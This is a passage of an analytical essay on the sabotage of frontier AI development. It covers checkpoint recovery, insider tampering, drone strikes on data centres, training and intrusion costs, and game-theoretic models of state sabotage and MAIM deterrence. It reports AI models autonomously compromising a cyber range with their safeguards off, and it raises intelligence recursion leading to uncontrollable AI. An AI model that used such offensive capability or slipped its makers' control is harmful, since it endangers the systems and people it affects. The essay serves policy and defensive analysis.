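In the second row, only about one attempt in six reaches the next save. The developer can recover most of the lost time by saving more often and restarting faster, but both are difficult. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that checkpoints are too large to save at every step without slowing the run. Reconnecting the machines takes longer as their number grows, and can take 1,000 seconds with just 2,048 GPUs.

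Some systems save checkpoints more often by keeping them in the computers' memory. According to *SCOUT* (2026), finding the fault then becomes the slowest part of recovery. Copies in memory disappear if the whole site loses power, so the developer still needs copies on disk, preferably at another site.

All these figures come from accidents. The average accident probably does less harm than sabotage would, because a saboteur might choose a worse moment or damage many machines at once. The figures are still good evidence that stopping a run once, without destroying its hardware or checkpoints, achieves very little.

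### Damage that nobody notices

A developer has to restart a corrupted training run from the latest checkpoint it knows to be sound. When something corrupts a run on day 30 and engineers notice on day 44, they lose two weeks of training, which is more than 700 times the average loss from an ordinary stoppage. If they have deleted their older checkpoints, they may have to start again from the beginning. If they never notice the corruption, they end up with a worse model and may draw the wrong conclusions from their experiments.

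A dispute at ByteDance shows how much the duration of interference matters. The company dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). ByteDance alleged that he had tampered with a model training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). Suing an intern is unusual in China, especially for so much (Insurance Journal, 2024). ByteDance said the interference had affected only a research project. It also rejected as exaggerated an online rumour that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars (TechNode, 2024).

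Tian denied involvement at first. In October 2026 he said on a podcast that he had stopped another intern's programs about five times in ten days because that intern had been stopping other people's. The Chinese technology site DoNews reports that a court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan. ByteDance has appealed.

Ifeng's *Intern dismissed by ByteDance now runs a start-up valued at $200 million* (2026, in Chinese) reports a very different account from some of his former colleagues. They say the interference lasted four months and affected two projects, one using about a hundred GPUs and the other developing a strategically important video generator. Ifeng found that two of the three named witnesses were joint first authors on the video project, so they were in a position to know what happened but also had a grievance.

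If Tian's account is right, five stoppages probably wasted a few hours of computing. Four months of unexplained failures would have done far more damage, because researchers and support engineers would have spent their time looking for faults in their own work, and restoring a checkpoint doesn't recover that time.

Deletion is easier to notice than corruption, but it can be harder to undo. In 2026 a Beijing court sentenced an engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and he had to pay his company more than 204,000 yuan, according to National Business Daily's *Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model* (2026, in Chinese). Sina's *Programmer deleted his company's core AI data to do private work* (2026, in Chinese) reports that he had deleted a large amount of the data so that he could do private work. An employee may have access to both the originals and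 the backups, so backups protect against insiders only if no single person can delete both.

### Data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

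AWS kept lengthening its estimate of the repair time. It first thought recovery could take "many hours", according to eeNews Europe. By 3 March it was warning customers of a prolonged recovery (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). On 30 April it said that restoring normal service could take several months, and it stopped billing customers in both countries (TRT World's *Amazon says its cloud regions in Bahrain, UAE suffered damage*). On 15 September it announced that it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one part of its UAE network. AWS is replacing the equipment but has given no date for restoring service.

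Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes AWS as saying that most affected customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers who kept their only copies in the damaged data centers lost them.

Keeping a second copy nearby was not always enough. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 km of each other but separate enough that one fire or power cut should not affect them all. The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain also covered several zones, more than AWS had designed its services to withstand. A developer that expects a war therefore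 needs a copy beyond the attacker's reach, even if a backup in the next town would be enough for accidents.

These repair times are probably longer than they would be in peacetime, because few companies would hurry to install expensive equipment where another drone might hit it. W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) describes reports of a second disruption in Bahrain within the same month, although AWS's status page did not list it as a new event. In April, Iran also threatened a data centre in Abu Dhabi that is part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is now considering putting data centres underground.

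### From missing chips to a late model

A developer that loses some of its chips can continue more slowly with the rest. If a training run loses a fraction f of its chips for D days and gets them back before the run ends, it finishes about fD days late. Suppose a 90-day run loses half its chips on day 45. If the developer replaces them after 30 days, the model is 15 days late. If it never replaces them, the remaining 45 days of work take 90 days, and the model is 45 days late.

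The developer can also take chips from other work. It might finish the run on time by cancelling experiments or serving fewer customers, but the attack would then lose it revenue or later research. An observer who looked only at the model's release date would conclude that the attack had failed.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI projects can survive attacks mainly because companies can replace what they lose. Companies can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere, and they may learn to spread a training run over many sites so that no single strike can stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, partly because they currently concentrate so many chips in one place.

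How quickly a developer can replace lost computing capacity depends on whether anyone has chips to spare. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce capacity is. He has an interest in Amazon building more, but Amazon's plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, supports his claim. Copie expects returns on such spending only after two to four years. Even with its wealth, Amazon had not replaced its Gulf sites after six months. A smaller developer that lost its main site would have to outbid others for capacity and would also need a site with enough power.

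Repeated attacks make this worse, as they do for a weapons programme. If an attacker destroys sites faster than the developer can replace them, the developer will run short of chips even if it has perfect copies of its files. Spreading the chips over ten sites reduces the damage from each strike to a tenth, as long as the sites don't share a power supply or another weak point. But the developer then has to train across slower long-distance connections or run its sites as separate projects.

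### Knowledge and the people who have it

If an attack wiped out a leading developer's files, much of what it had learned would survive elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. In late 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the leaders by some months. Researchers elsewhere have therefore learned or worked out most of what they need to match a leading model within months.

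The lag is only a rough guide to how fast knowledge spreads. Followers also need time to obtain chips and train their models, so the knowledge may reach them sooner than the lag suggests. But they learn partly from what the leader releases, and would catch up more slowly if an attack stopped those releases. Given the same chips, the leader's own staff should rebuild the model faster than a follower could build it, because they have already done it once.

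In a contest, however, the attacker cares about who ends up ahead. If a leader with a six-month advantage loses eight months, it falls two months behind. A delay that would be short for a weapons programme can therefore decide an AI race, even if the knowledge survives and the world loses little progress. Theft also narrows the gap. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and it would still have the copy after an attack on the developer.

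Knowledge survives less well when a whole country's research is under attack. On 6 April 2026 an airstrike hit Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering university. In an open letter, the university blamed the United States and Israel and said the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). Hearst (2026), in *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, reports that the university's AI centre had spent two years training models in Persian, and that a student who worked there said it had lost most of its equipment.

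Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, responded that the country's knowledge was "not embedded in concrete". The Institute for Science and International Security, writing about the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025, argues that knowledge can still be forgotten or lost. The Sharif case partly supports both views. The centre's staff presumably still know how to train a Persian model, but they can't restore decades of data from memory, and sanctions make new chips hard to get. Staff can also leave, and SciDev.Net's *Iran war hits 'centres of hope', halts science research* (2026) warns that recovery could take years because of a brain drain. A rich company with offices in several countries differs from Sharif because it could move its experts instead of losing them.

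### When AI systems do the research

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that capable AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country with more chips in effect has a larger workforce. AI systems already do part of the research at leading developers. As that part grows, an attack that destroys a developer's chips will also remove more of its research labour.

To see how much this matters, suppose research needs labour and computing for experiments in equal measure, and that AI systems do a share a of the labour. If the developer loses a fraction f of its chips, both the experiments and the AI labour shrink by that fraction, while the human labour stays the same. Compared with its speed before the attack, research then continues at

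$$\sqrt{(1-af)(1-f)}$$

| AI's share of research labour | Speed after losing half the chips | Speed after losing 90% of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 32% |
| 50% | 61% | 23% |
| 90% | 52% | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% |

Automation makes only a moderate difference when the developer loses half its chips, because the lack of experiments would slow human researchers too. After losing 90% of its chips, a fully automated developer keeps a third as much of its former speed as one that relies on people. In the middle rows, a developer might do a little better than shown by moving its remaining chips between experiments and AI labour.

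Each month lost also matters more if AI has made research faster. Suppose full automation has multiplied its speed by five. A developer that runs at 10% of that speed for six months loses 5.4 months of progress, which would have taken 27 months at the old pace. Without automation, it would lose about 4.1 months of progress from the same loss of chips over the same period. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article similarly argues that if development accelerates, even a short lead could become a large gap in capability, which gives the follower more reason to sabotage the leader. The commenter also expects a fully automated research effort to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

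AIs that do research are easier to replace than human researchers. A developer that loses its best engineers may need years to train others, but it can restore an AI from a copy of the weights as soon as it has chips to run it on. Automating research therefore makes a developer less vulnerable to losing staff but more vulnerable to losing chips. While chips are scarce, the greater vulnerability to losing them probably matters more, so durability is likely to fall.

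It could fall further if people stop practising the work. Staff who have spent years supervising AIs that do research may no longer be able to do it themselves, or to tell whether a restored copy of one is sound. If that copy is corrupted, every experiment it runs is suspect.

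## Cyber disruption and the cost of frontier training runs

A state or company that wants to overtake an AI developer can spend money on its own research or on slowing the developer down. Most of the cost of sabotage comes on top of the price of breaking into a computer network, and the victim loses less than the full price of a frontier training run. Sabotage is therefore less of a bargain than it appears from comparing the price of a break-in, which has collapsed, with the price of a training run, which keeps rising.

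### What a run costs

In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses data from the research group Epoch AI to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date. As of July 2026, that run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

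These sums cover only the last step in building a model. Developers first run experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went into the final runs of released models. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Ruining a final run therefore leaves intact most of what a developer's spending on research and development computing paid for.

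Even the final training run is hard to destroy. If a run costs $500 million and lasts 90 days, the 27 minutes of work lost in an average stoppage are worth only about $100,000, as long as the checkpoints are sound.

### What an intrusion costs

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

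The institute had hardened the new network, but nobody was actively defending it. The models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. A leading AI developer employs people who watch for intruders, so an attempt there would probably cost more and fail more often. Even so, attacks have become cheaper, and more attackers will soon benefit. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses.

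A break-in only gives the attacker access, and sabotage is worthwhile only if that access leads to a lasting delay. The attacker has to learn how the developer works and what it would struggle to replace, and has to keep paying specialists through failed attempts. Even the lowest estimate of Stuxnet's cost was about $10 million. If an operation against an AI developer cost $50 million, a $168 intrusion would be about 0.0003% of the total. AI may also make the intelligence work cheaper, but the attacker would still face any retaliation by the victim.

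### Paying for a month's lead

Suppose only lead time matters, so that delaying the rival by a month is worth as much as gaining a month of progress. An operation succeeds with probability q, and success causes a lasting delay of D months. It costs K to carry out and R in expected retaliation, both in billions of dollars. (R no longer means restart time.) The attacker's own research yields m months of progress per extra billion. Sabotage then pays better than effort when

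$$\frac{q\,D}{K+R} > m$$

This is the condition from the additive contest, $b/c_s > a/c_e$, with months of lead in place of points.

Developers do not publish m, but their spending gives a rough idea of it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of that pays for serving customers. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on training models. If half of the third-quarter bill went into research and training, $5 billion bought three months of progress, or 0.6 months per billion. An extra billion probably buys less progress than an average one, so 0.5 is a reasonable assumption for m.

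The other values are guesses, chosen to show how the formula works. Suppose q is 0.3, D is one month and K is $0.05 billion. Without retaliation, the operation buys an expected 0.3 months of lead for $0.05 billion, or 6 months per billion dollars, which is twelve times what effort buys. But sabotage buys more lead per dollar than effort only while K + R is below qD/m, which is $0.6 billion, so effort is the better choice once expected retaliation exceeds $0.55 billion.

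The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Sabotage's advantage over effort if R = 0 | Value of R at which sabotage stops winning ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 times | 0.55 |
| The operation is free | No limit | 0.60 |
| The operation costs $0.3 billion | 2 times | 0.30 |
| The chance of success is 5% | 2 times | 0.05 |
| The delay is one week | 2.8 times | 0.09 |
| The delay is six months | 72 times | 3.55 |
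| A billion buys 2.4 months of progress | 2.5 times | 0.08 |

Making the operation free raises the limit on retaliation by only $0.05 billion. Cheaper hacking therefore matters to an attacker that fears heavy retaliation mainly if it also makes success more likely. Lower costs matter more to attackers that expect no retaliation.

The last row uses OpenAI's spending in 2024, when it spent $5 billion on computing and made twelve months of progress. If developers now have to spend several times as much for each month of progress, sabotage becomes more attractive relative to effort, even if the price of sabotage hasn't changed.

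Retaliation in kind is a weak deterrent in this example. If the rival is certain to respond with an equally effective operation, the attacker expects to lose 0.3 months, which would cost $0.6 billion to buy back. That is just enough to make effort the better choice. If the chance of a response is 90%, R falls to $0.54 billion and sabotage is still slightly better. The risk of a wider conflict is a much stronger deterrent. If a war would cost the attacker $1 trillion, sabotage is the worse choice if it raises the probability of war by more than about 1 in 1,800.

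R includes only the retaliation that the attack provokes, so it is close to zero for a state that expects to be sabotaged whatever it does.

An intruder might also gain more by stealing than by destroying. If a stolen model moves a follower forward by three months, the same operation gains 18 months of lead per billion spent, before counting any retaliation, which is three times as much as sabotage. In a comment on the article by Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of sabotage as a deterrent says theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. But copying a rival's work is closer to effort.

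Followers have another reason not to disrupt the leader's research. Denain and Wu explain that followers can learn from a leader's publications, study how its models behave and train on data those models generate. They mention Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. If half of a follower's progress depends on what the leader releases, delaying the leader by a month also delays the follower by half a month. The limit on R then falls from $0.55 billion to $0.25 billion.

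### What the rivals are competing for

In a winner-take-all race, the size of the prize cancels out of the comparison, as in any contest for a fixed prize. It can still matter indirectly, because a state that fears domination will keep adding to its research budget until chips and engineers run short and extra money buys very little. If another $1 billion bought only 0.02 months of progress, sabotage would beat effort until R reached about $15 billion. Whether AI would really bring domination therefore matters to the calculation.

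Many arguments about the AI race concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. The country that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail.

Suppose each month of progress is worth $1 billion to the country that makes it and $0.5 billion to its rival, through trade and published research. Each month of lead also moves $1 billion from the follower to the leader. If country A gains a month through effort, it is $2 billion better off. If it delays country B by a month, it gains $1 billion from the lead but loses $0.5 billion in spillovers. Delaying B by a month is now worth only a quarter as much to A as gaining a month itself, and the limit on R falls to $0.10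 billion.

Concern for relative gains pushes the limit back up. The next table shows the value of R, in billions of dollars, at which sabotage stops beating effort under the earlier payoff $\pi_A - k\,\pi_B$.

| Weight on the rival's payoff (k) | Winner-take-all | Shared benefits, a month's lead moves $1bn | Shared benefits, a month's lead moves $0.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Sabotage never wins |
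| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

When k is 1, a country cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, so shared benefits give B no protection.

A rival's progress can also be dangerous in itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously. They argue that even a country's allies would have reason for alarm, because the result might be impossible to control. In the shared-benefits example, suppose each month of B's progress costs A $0.5 billion in expected accidents instead of bringing it $0.5 billion in spillovers. If A considers its own research safe and k is zero, the limit on R rises from $0.10 billion to $0.40 billion. If A thinks its own research is just as dangerous, it has more reason to seek an agreement that slows both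 countries.

### Which payoffs lead to mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other in equilibrium.

The shared-benefits example, with k at zero and no retaliation, has the same structure. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's, in billions of dollars, relative to the outcome if neither attacked. The numbers are illustrative and are not Root's.

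| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −0.6, 0.1 |
| A sabotages | 0.1, −0.6 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Whatever B does, A gains a net $0.1 billion by attacking. Its expected gain is $0.15 billion after subtracting lost spillovers, and the operation costs $0.05 billion. B loses $0.6 billion, but A ignores that loss. Cooperation can therefore produce by far the most growth but still be unstable, because an attacker bears so little of the loss it causes.

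Fairly small changes remove the dilemma. A holds back if it expects retaliation from outside the game, such as sanctions, to cost it more than $0.1 billion. It also holds back if spillovers are worth more than about $0.83 billion a month, or if a month's lead moves less than about $0.67 billion. Root's equilibrium therefore describes two countries well if they gain a lot from being ahead, share little and expect no punishment. This doesn't show that the United States and China are in that position.

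Repeated play usually makes cooperation easier, because a victim can retaliate in the next round. If B would answer one attack by sabotaging A in every later round, A would gain $0.1 billion once and then lose $0.5 billion in each of those rounds. A should hold back as long as the chance of another round is above about 17%. If B could identify A as the attacker only one time in five, the chance of another round would have to be at least 50% to deter A.

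Root nevertheless finds that repetition strengthens the incentive to compete, possibly because a decisive breakthrough would end the race and leave no later round in which to punish the winner. Pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce also strengthen this incentive. Cooperation becomes more plausible in Root's final version, which adds the growing danger of misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intended.

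Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out similar payoffs for racing. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They argue that real countries don't face these payoffs, because racing makes catastrophes such as preventive war or loss of control more likely, even for the winner. If racing alone were worth less than 3, each country would prefer to hold back whenever it expected the other to. A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also rejects the comparison.

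These objections concern racing, not sabotage. A country that decides racing is dangerous has less reason to race but may have more reason to sabotage a rival that does.

### Would states carry it out?

The best-known case for expecting sabotage is Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, states would be reluctant to try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

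The two sides disagree about how much an attack could achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide, that security at most developers is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

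Both could be right, because delaying one project is much easier than disabling a country's whole AI industry. A short delay may be enough for a rival that is close behind, but not for a state that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), because the developer would recover and try again. A cyber operation that leaves the chips and backups intact is also unlikely to cause even the one-month delay assumed above.

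The threat also might not make anyone stop. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in 2025 that a country that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. In the example the threat is weaker, because a country that carries on faces only a 30% chance of a one-month delay. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still steer a country away from the riskiest research, and that protecting a project diverts money from it.

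The second answer is stronger than it may look. Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. If a developer of that size moved 5% of that money from research to protection, it would lose about a month of progress a year at the assumed value of m, while the attack would set it back only 0.3 months on average. This resembles the discouragement effect, in that expecting sabotage can do more harm than suffering it, but the protection also makes later attacks less likely to work.

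Wildeford and Delaney give more weight to retaliation. They point out that in its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or on anyone knowing who was responsible, because the sabotage stops the project either way. That explains why a developer might fear an attack, but not why a state would carry one out, since the attacker still bears R.

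Wildeford and Delaney list the difficulty of identifying an attacker among the reasons why MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. But that difficulty also makes sabotage more attractive, because a state that expects to stay hidden expects little retaliation. Poor attribution could therefore lead to a lot of sabotage and little deterrence.

States would also have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent of a missile launch in AI development, which advances in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as the threshold, and say that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks. They also argue that a vague threshold can deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring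 a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the country's power grid with a cyberattack.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither country faces a moment of sudden defeat. If that is right, a month's lead is worth less and states have less reason to accept a high R. The argument would fail if automated research accelerated as sharply as Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

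Governments' beliefs matter as much as the facts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also warn that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries can reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that constant mutual suspicion could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

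Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing and make their systems harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over restricting progress. Under the formula, if better protection cut the chance of successful sabotage to 10% and the delay to a week, a $50 million operation would gain only 0.46 months of lead per billion dollars. Effort gains 0.5, so sabotage would be the worse use of money even without retaliation.

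Hendrycks and Khoja object that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic. They suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Protection removes the easier option of a cyberattack but not the fear that motivates it. A state that merely wants a larger share of the market would probably put its money back into research, but one that expects to be conquered might turn to something more violent. The promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes are meant to reduce that fear, though he concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.
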